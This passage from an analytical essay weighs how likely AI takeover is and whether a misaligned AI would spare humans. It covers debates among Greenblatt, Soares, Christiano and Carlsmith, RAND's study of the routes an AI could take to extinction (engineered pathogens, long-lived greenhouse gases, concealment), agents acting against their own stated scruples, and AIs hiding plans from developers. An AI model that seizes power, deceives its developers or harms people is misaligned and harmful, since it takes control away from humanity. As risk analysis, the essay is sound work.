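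A critic of Greenblatt, commenting on a copy of the Redwood Research notes, objects that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI might always find something it would rather do with a galaxy than save the Earth.

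Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that an AI that merely preferred people alive, all else equal, would not meet that definition. He accepts that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would probably not spare anyone, but argues that an AI may also care about what it does to those who already exist. He says that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The critic thinks this way of caring is natural for humans but a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

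The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. Some of the agents asked whether it was ethical, so training on human writing can at least teach AIs to express scruples, but these doubts seldom changed what the agents did. We do not know whether a superintelligence would keep such scruples, or whether they would have influenced the agents more if acting on them had required the agents to give up almost nothing.

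An AI with a lasting concern for people might still not preserve us as we are. Soares suggests that an AI that cared about something like humans might replace us with an improved imitation. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might change it to reduce wild animals' suffering or to suit their own tastes. An AI's slight motives could also lead it to destroy humanity rather than spare it. Greenblatt's critic imagines an AI that kills everyone in the process of making the Earth more beautiful or filling it with intelligent life.

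### Help from other powers

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them in case it one day met aliens who valued human survival and would trade for it. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but most people who hope an AI will leave them alone don't mean this.

A stranger proposal involves acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. In this proposal, a civilisation elsewhere would simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward the ones that treat them kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in such a simulation. If the reward were worth a thousandth of everything the AI expected to own, a one in a million chance of being in the simulation would justify spending a billionth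 of its resources on keeping people alive.

This reasoning works only if the AI takes such possibilities seriously and someone is willing to compensate it for sparing people. Greenblatt notes that other civilisations might prefer to use their resources for something else, though it could be enough if a small fraction of them cared. The reader who doubted his 85 percent thinks trade with aliens is the most likely reason for an AI to spare people, but gives it only 5 to 10 percent. Most aliens, even kind ones, might be just as happy with a trillion contented beings of another kind. Outside powers could also reward an AI for harming people, perhaps as a threat, and that might be worse than extinction. Nobody has evidence about whether such powers exist or what they want, so these arguments are more a reason for uncertainty than for hope.

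### Other estimates

Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, though he puts the probability closer to 50 percent than 99. He thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. An AI with no rivals would lose very little by slowing down for a few days to protect people, but an AI with rivals might lose everything if one of them used the delay to get ahead. So a single dominant AI might be safer for the survivors than several evenly matched ones, although having several might make a takeover less likely. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

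In 2023 Christiano also published probabilities using the broad definition of takeover, which does not require AIs to seize power. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, made up of 15 percent for systems that humans build and 7 percent for systems that those systems later build. He gave an 11 percent chance that, within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, most humans would die because of a takeover.

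Christiano's 11 percent for takeovers that kill most people counts only deaths within the ten years, so dividing it by his 22 percent for takeover could understate the chance that a takeover would eventually kill most people. The division gives 50 percent, but if he gave a further 3 percent to takeovers that kill most people later, the answer would be 14 ÷ 22, or about 64 percent. By "most" he means more than half, so the figures do not give a probability of extinction. He warns that his numbers change from day to day and that he might say 33 percent on one day and 66 on another.

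Another reader replied to Greenblatt with a much higher estimate, that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. This reader expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and the AI would then either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to hold together until their defences fail and then collapse, much as deaths in a pandemic rise sharply once the hospitals are full. The reader compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though the fatal ones often kill everyone on board.

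The reader gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If half of the people die on average in the middle group, and only the first two groups count as takeovers, expected deaths in a takeover are

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89 percent

This matches the reader's figure, but it assumes that no takeover would leave almost everyone alive. If 13 of the 63 percentage points were instead takeovers with hardly any deaths, the same calculation would give 33 ÷ 50, or 66 percent. The argument that people would fight back also applies mainly to the struggle for control. Once an AI had effectively all power, it might be able to stop a rebellion without killing many people.

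These estimates are best read as statements of personal belief. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then said it felt more like a third, and later lowered it to about 20 percent.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked only whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so numerous, adaptable and widespread.

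The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, they could not hit everyone, irradiate all the farmland or raise as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

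Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and could keep going after society collapsed. He concludes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it.

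The difficulty of killing every human is not evidence against takeover. An AI could rule people without killing them, as human governments do, and the 800,000 survivors in RAND's pandemic scenario would be unable to take back the world. Killing everyone would also be much easier after a takeover, because an AI with effectively all power would already control the factories and weapons and would no longer need to hide. Existential Risk Observatory makes this point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, its reply to the study. Historical genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it even with simple technology, and an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to act quickly.

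Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three methods they studied, but it does not cover Greenblatt's main route to extinction, in which people die as a side effect of the AIs' industrial growth.

### What the survivors would lose

If an AI spared people because doing so took few resources, they would probably also receive very little. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to humanity would use the rest for its own purposes. People might live comfortably on Earth or, as Soares suggests, on an asteroid that the AI turned into a computer. But they would have no say over the rest of the universe, and no way to object if the AI changed its mind.

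If humans survive a takeover, whether it is still an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value would have come from what they did with the resources they lost. Someone who thinks the future could contain vast numbers of flourishing people across many galaxies will say nearly all of that value is lost unless the AI creates something equally good. But a person who cares mainly about people alive now and their descendants on Earth may think much less is lost, if those people are treated well.

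In *Freedom, AI and God* (2025), the philosopher Luck defends the idea that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. *Super-AI*, from his university, Charles Sturt, describes the question as whether an AI that might limit our freedom and treat us like pets would be preferable to no super-AI at all. Republican political philosophers would object that someone whose master could interfere at any time is unfree, however kind the master is. Humans kept like pets might have pleasant lives, but those lives would depend entirely on the AI's continued goodwill.

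Luck's title compares a ruling AI with God. Many religious people believe that God could overrule any choice they make, and do not think their lives are worse for it. But they also believe that God is perfectly good and will never change. People ruled by an AI would need similar confidence in its character, and an AI that had just taken power by deceit or force would have given them good reason to doubt it. Luck's argument is therefore more persuasive for a friendly AI that people knowingly chose to obey, which would not be a takeover, than for a misaligned one that happened to tolerate them.

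A related argument concerns what the AI would do with everything else. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers handing the future to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that these AIs would only have to do better than humans would, and that humans are likely to fall far short of the best possible future. Human values will probably change a great deal over long periods anyway. The essay also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern nearby space while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

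But the fact that an AI seized power is evidence about its values. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* expects AI values to be better than an average person's, by human standards, but also much more uncertain. Suppose that, on a scale of how good their values are, nine in ten people score 2 and the rest score −2, while eight in ten AIs score 5 and the rest score −8. The AIs have the higher average, 2.4 compared with 1.6. But if only those with negative scores would seize power, the ruler after an AI takeover would score −8, compared with −2 after a human takeover.

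The numbers are invented, and different ones could make the human ruler come out worse. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* says that several people who had considered the question earlier concluded that human takeover would probably be better on average than AI takeover. Even if AIs have good values on average, that offers little reassurance about one that has seized the world against people's wishes.

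### Whether the odds of extinction should change what anyone does

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the number of deaths should rarely affect decisions, because takeover would be terrible whether it killed 25 percent of people or 90 percent. Christiano likewise says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

One commenter on Soares's post disagrees, at least about what to tell the public. The commenter argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If extinction is far from certain, telling people they will almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting policies for false reasons. The commenter compares this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replies that his post was only about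 indifferent AIs. He also doubts that most people would care so little about the wider future if they thought about it carefully.

The odds of surviving a takeover can also affect decisions about how quickly to build AI, at least for someone who counts only the lives of people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, so that delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. If a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people, the delay saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points. If a takeover would kill 90 percent, a reduction of about 0.8 points is enough. The difference in death toll affects the decision only if the reduction falls between those two figures, and nobody can currently estimate the effect of a delay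 that precisely.

Whether AIs would spare people matters more for work that would help people survive a takeover than for work to prevent one. Developers might, for instance, try to give AI systems a lasting reluctance to kill, as a fallback in case the rest of alignment fails. If most AIs that took over would spare people anyway, the fallback would save fewer lives. If nearly all of them would otherwise be indifferent to human survival, it could decide whether anyone survived. But on Soares's view, it would then be almost as hard to achieve as alignment itself.

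## How likely takeover is once the steps are combined

The argument for expecting takeover depends on six claims all being true. If someone gives each claim a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 53 percent. A person can therefore find every claim likely and still think takeover is less likely than not. Critics often rely on this point. Defenders reply that people who multiply the steps tend to get the numbers wrong, nearly always by making takeover look too unlikely.

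### Two estimates built from steps

Carlsmith put a probability on each of his six premises, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, sets them beside the answers of professional forecasters. His own numbers multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This is his 2021 estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The last factor is his probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Without it, the result is 5.4 percent, his closest figure to an estimate of takeover. The first factor is the chance that anyone can build the relevant systems by 2070. If we assume they can, the chance of disempowerment rises to 8.3 percent.

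In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubling a single factor doubles the total, so raising the chance that power-seeking grows into full disempowerment from 40 to 80 percent would be enough to produce a change of that size. He described his numbers as very unstable. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent.

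A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a similar calculation in a 2025 essay, but listed the things that might save us. The critic gave a 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70 percent that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, 70 percent that better methods solve the problem if ordinary training doesn't, 60 percent that a near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down, and 20 percent that the AI couldn't win anyway. Each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The chance that all five fail is

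0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percent, for an AI that kills or disempowers everyone. The critic regards this as a frighteningly high number, roughly the risk of death in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before.

### The same premises, four sets of numbers

Good Judgment, a company that organises "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), asked some of them to review Carlsmith's report. They answered alone first, then debated on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. Two other reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Soares, also gave probabilities for all six premises. Soares gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, choosing them quickly and to the nearest 5 percent.

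| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 80% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
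| This grows until nearly all humans are disempowered | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six multiplied | 0.2% | 5% | 30% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and almost as worried as Lifland. Multiplying the probabilities for those three gives 42 percent for the superforecasters and 44 percent for Lifland. They disagreed much more about what happens once misaligned systems are in use, where the last three probabilities multiply to 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 68 percent for Lifland. These forecasters therefore disagreed far more about whether misaligned AI would do enormous damage and whether people could contain it than about whether alignment is hard, the question on which public debate concentrates.

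Carlsmith points out that the gap on the last premise reflects ethics more than forecasting. A superforecaster who gave that premise 40 percent may expect the same future as Carlsmith but think it less bad. That row can therefore be left out when estimating how likely takeover is.

The superforecasters also estimated the total chance of catastrophe directly. Their median was 1 percent, five times the product of their median answers to the separate premises. A group's median answers need not multiply to its median total. Still, if 40 percent of disempowerments would be catastrophes, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe implies a 2.5 percent chance of disempowerment, whereas multiplying the first five premises gives 0.5 percent. On a different question, the same project's forecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if AI with general human-level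 ability arrives by 2070. Much of that difference may come from the extra 130 years.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the forecasters' lower ones. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and their accuracy is less proven on questions decades ahead than on short-term ones. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. But he accepts that he should move some way toward their view, because he would have become more confident if their estimates had been higher than his.

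### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 percent chance of passing them all. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks that breaking an event into stages encourages a mistake, and *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Silver's forecast as its main example.

According to the passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes from him, the most important part of the mistake is multiplying the wrong probabilities. The forecaster should estimate each stage as if all the earlier ones had already happened, and should take account of what that would reveal. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. On Silver's reasoning, he had at best an even chance at each of the other two, or 25 percent for both, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent,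 as *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If Silver had used 75 percent for the last two stages combined and kept the rest of his forecast, his 2 percent would have become only 6 percent. He may therefore have been right that the nomination was unlikely, even though he misjudged how the later stages depended on the earlier ones.

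People also avoid extreme probabilities because they sound overconfident. Someone who won't go above 90 percent for anything can make any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. Soares estimates that a forecaster who stays near 50 percent at each of n steps, trying to seem reasonably uncertain, will end up with a total near 1 in 2^n. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Soares himself got 77 percent from a three-step version of the argument and 69 percent from the six-step version, even though he was watching for the fallacy.

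The last problem is that takeover might happen without every step occurring. A company could release a dangerous system by accident, for example, even if it had no strong incentive to deploy it. Carlsmith thought such cases made up less than half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would rise from 5 percent to 10 percent.

Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning altogether, which goes too far. If an event requires several things to happen, its probability is the product of their conditional probabilities, and a forecaster who never writes those down can give an inconsistent estimate without noticing. Carlsmith's example of a prediction that should be split up is that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Judging it as a single story would make it easy to miss how many things have to happen for it to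 come true.

### Steps with a common cause

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose takeover requires five steps, and there is an even chance that controlling superintelligence is hard or easy. If it is hard, each step is 90 percent likely. If it is easy, each is 10 percent likely. Before anyone knows which is true, every step has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying these gives

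0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

The true figure is much higher. If control is hard, the probability of all five steps happening is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If control is easy, it is close to zero. The average of the two is about 30 percent.

Conditional probabilities give the right answer. The first step has a probability of 50 percent. If it happens, control is probably hard, because the step was nine times as likely in that case. The chance that control is hard is now 90 percent, so the chance of the second step is

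0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By the same method, the third step is 89 percent likely and the last two are each almost exactly 90 percent likely. Multiplying all five gives 30 percent again. A forecaster who thought about each step separately and gave each one 50 percent would get a combined estimate of about 3 percent, which is too low by a factor of about ten.

The 2025 essay's numbers may contain a mild form of this error. Its author gives better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working, the same as ordinary training. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than its author expected, so better methods should look less promising too. Suppose their chance falls to 40 percent, the chance of a successful shutdown falls to 40 percent, and the chance that the AI couldn't win falls to 10 percent. The total becomes

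0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09

which is more than three times the original. Yet even if every later safeguard were certain to fail, the total would be only 27 percent, because the essay gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance of success at the start. Carlsmith's first three premises similarly limit his total to 21 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy can explain why a careful person's estimate is several times too low. It can't turn these estimates into near-certainty, so a defender of near-certainty also has to show that alignment is much harder than these authors believe.

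People disagree about how strongly the real steps depend on one another. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agrees that some steps may share causes, such as very fast AI progress or societies being generally incompetent at responding to danger. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives or how well governments react to it. These are facts about different things, and learning one may provide little evidence about the others.

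One step can also make the next less likely. A system that did a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments, and they might then prevent anything worse. Someone who expects this should give full disempowerment a low probability, as the superforecasters did. Soares expects few such warnings and doubts that people would use one well, since a pandemic that cost about $10 trillion did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith found that comparison fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked a stronger reaction. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centers.

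### Asking how people stay safe

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's breakdown leads people to ask how a disaster would happen, when they should also ask how the world would reach lasting safety. He compares this to a board game in which good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. With AI, that might mean the main developers have agreed to slow down, safe systems monitor for dangerous ones, and researchers have had time to solve alignment. Until the world reaches such a position, each new developer brings another chance of disaster.

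As with the chance that at least one AI would reject every deal, small risks from many developers add up quickly unless their systems would all fail for the same reason. People can easily miss this when they picture a single system. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. He objected to a broader focus on good outcomes because it would bring in misuse, disappointing futures and risks unrelated to misaligned AI.

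Soares makes a related complaint. In Carlsmith's version, disaster needs many things to go wrong, while survival needs only one of them to go right. The opposite arrangement is also possible. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would conclude that humanity had a 22.5 percent chance. (Soares offers these figures as an illustration, not as his own view.)

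Carlsmith replies that humanity may not need to meet all three conditions. For example, a rushed research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If there were a 30 percent chance of surviving without meeting all three, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 percent. So the survival calculation has the same weakness as the disaster calculation, because it treats helpful conditions as necessary.

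*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to disaster can inflate a probability, just as listing many stages can deflate one. If an AI has ten routes to power and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works appears to be about 65 percent. But suppose every route requires the AI to hide its plans from its developers, and it has only a 20 percent chance of doing so. If it succeeds, each route works half the time. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 20 percent.

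### Starting from past cases

Another approach is to start with how often something has happened in similar cases, known as a "reference class", and then adjust for what is different about the current case. Good forecasters often do this. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for superhuman AI. Depending on the class and the method of averaging, they imply a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. They also imply that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources humans would otherwise have had.

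One class is species that met a newly intelligent competitor, mainly humans. His estimates of the share that die out as a result range from zero to 67 percent, averaging about 7 percent or 0.5 percent depending on the method. This class fits the chimpanzee comparison well, but species may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI. Another class covers things people have feared might end humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, and gives an estimate of at most 0.06 percent. But unlike an asteroid, an AI that wanted to kill people could plan how to do it.

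A third possibility is to treat AI as one more threatening invention. Since no invention has caused human extinction, a standard statistical rule gives the next one a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) chance of doing so, where n is the number of threatening inventions so far. That chance is about 6 percent if n is 7 and 0.6 percent if n is 80. The result depends almost entirely on which inventions count as threatening, and there is no objective way to decide that.

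Governments and companies are another comparison for AI, since they can do things no individual can. Their share of resources, on various measures, averages about 20 to 30 percent. This helps to explain why Freitas-Groff's averages for AI control, about 16 to 26 percent, are so much higher than his figures for extinction. His averages for control are expected shares, not probabilities of takeover. An expected share of 20 percent could mean a one in five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that AI controls a fifth of the economy while people remain in charge. People might also have granted the control willingly.

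Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts that the choice involves judgement and offers his numbers as a starting point. They are most useful against extreme views on either side. Most of the classes do not support a probability of extinction above one half, but together they give a basis for taking AI risk seriously that does not depend on a chain of speculative steps.

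### What the surveys ask

Surveys of experts are hard to compare because they ask about different outcomes. Respondents to a 2008 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put the chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 at 5 percent. In 2017 the median machine-learning researcher also gave a 5 percent chance, but of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI, with no deadline. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of takeover, because the first excludes takeovers that people survive and the second includes disasters in which no AI seizes power.

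In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans failed to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The wording probably made researchers think of something they had overlooked, so a difference of a few percentage points between surveys may be weak evidence of what experts believe.

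Superforecasters usually give lower answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts. The organizers asked the two groups to debate, and they still disagreed at the end. But one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that their group barely argued and that most superforecasters had not studied the arguments in depth. Superforecasters have also badly underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason to give their long-range forecasts less weight.

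People who work on AI safety give much higher answers, around 30 percent in one survey that asked about a drastic loss of the future's value. They know the arguments best, but they often chose this work because they already thought the danger was great. Selection also affects sceptics, who rarely spend years studying a risk they consider imaginary. So neither group's average is a reliable guide to what an informed and impartial person would believe.

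Disagreement this wide may come more from different views about causes and the future than from different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI research. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. For each pair that conflicted, they looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40 percent of these were about what causes what, 26 percent about what will happen, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values.

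One of their pairs was LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Four of their disagreements followed from their different forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Similarly, in the example of linked steps, one underlying fact changes the probability of almost everything else. If many experts' views have this structure, it would explain how intelligent people can assess the same six premises and arrive at 0.2 percent and 69 percent.

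Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had to infer some of them. The arguments people make in public may also not be their reasons for holding their views. But a separate project, in which experts on opposite sides worked together for months, also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. That is mildly encouraging, because evidence can settle such questions but not a conflict of values.

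### How confident anyone can be

Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. For five steps to reach that total, each would need a probability of about 99.9 percent, given the steps before it. A person might be that sure of one step, but it is hard to be that sure of all five when they concern the motives of machines that don't exist yet and the reactions of future governments.

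Kraus (2025) reaches a similar verdict without calculating a probability in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Even someone who gave the pessimistic answer to each of his three questions a probability of 90 percent would get 73 percent for all three together. He adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so sceptics can't claim to have been proved right either.

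Confidence that takeover won't happen is also hard to justify. Suppose someone thinks a takeover has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, but accepts each of the first five claims at 80 percent. Those five multiply to 33 percent, so they would have to be about 99.7 percent sure that people will notice the danger and stop the AI in time. The record of 2026, which includes both prompt pauses and repeated incidents, does not support that much confidence. Giving each of the six claims about 32 percent also produces 1 in 1,000 and sounds moderate, but multiplying those numbers would be a mistake if the claims share a cause.

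William MacAskill puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high", for example between 1 and 40 percent. That range includes Carlsmith, Lifland and the 2025 essay, but not *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. MacAskill objects that the book argues for near-certainty when the evidence supports only serious concern. One defender of the book replied that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything necessary will go right, which would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that a 10 percent chance was not what the book claimed.

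Carlsmith suggests that anyone who distrusts long calculations instead ask how likely MIRI is to be right. Suppose an optimist's own analysis puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent, but she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Soares's 77 percent is the better estimate. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 77, or about 9 percent. A pessimist who starts at 99 percent and gives the superforecasters' 1 percent the same chance of being right should come down to about 89 percent. The optimist's estimate of disaster rises almost ninefold and the pessimist's estimate of survival rises about elevenfold, although each still thinks the other side is probably wrong.
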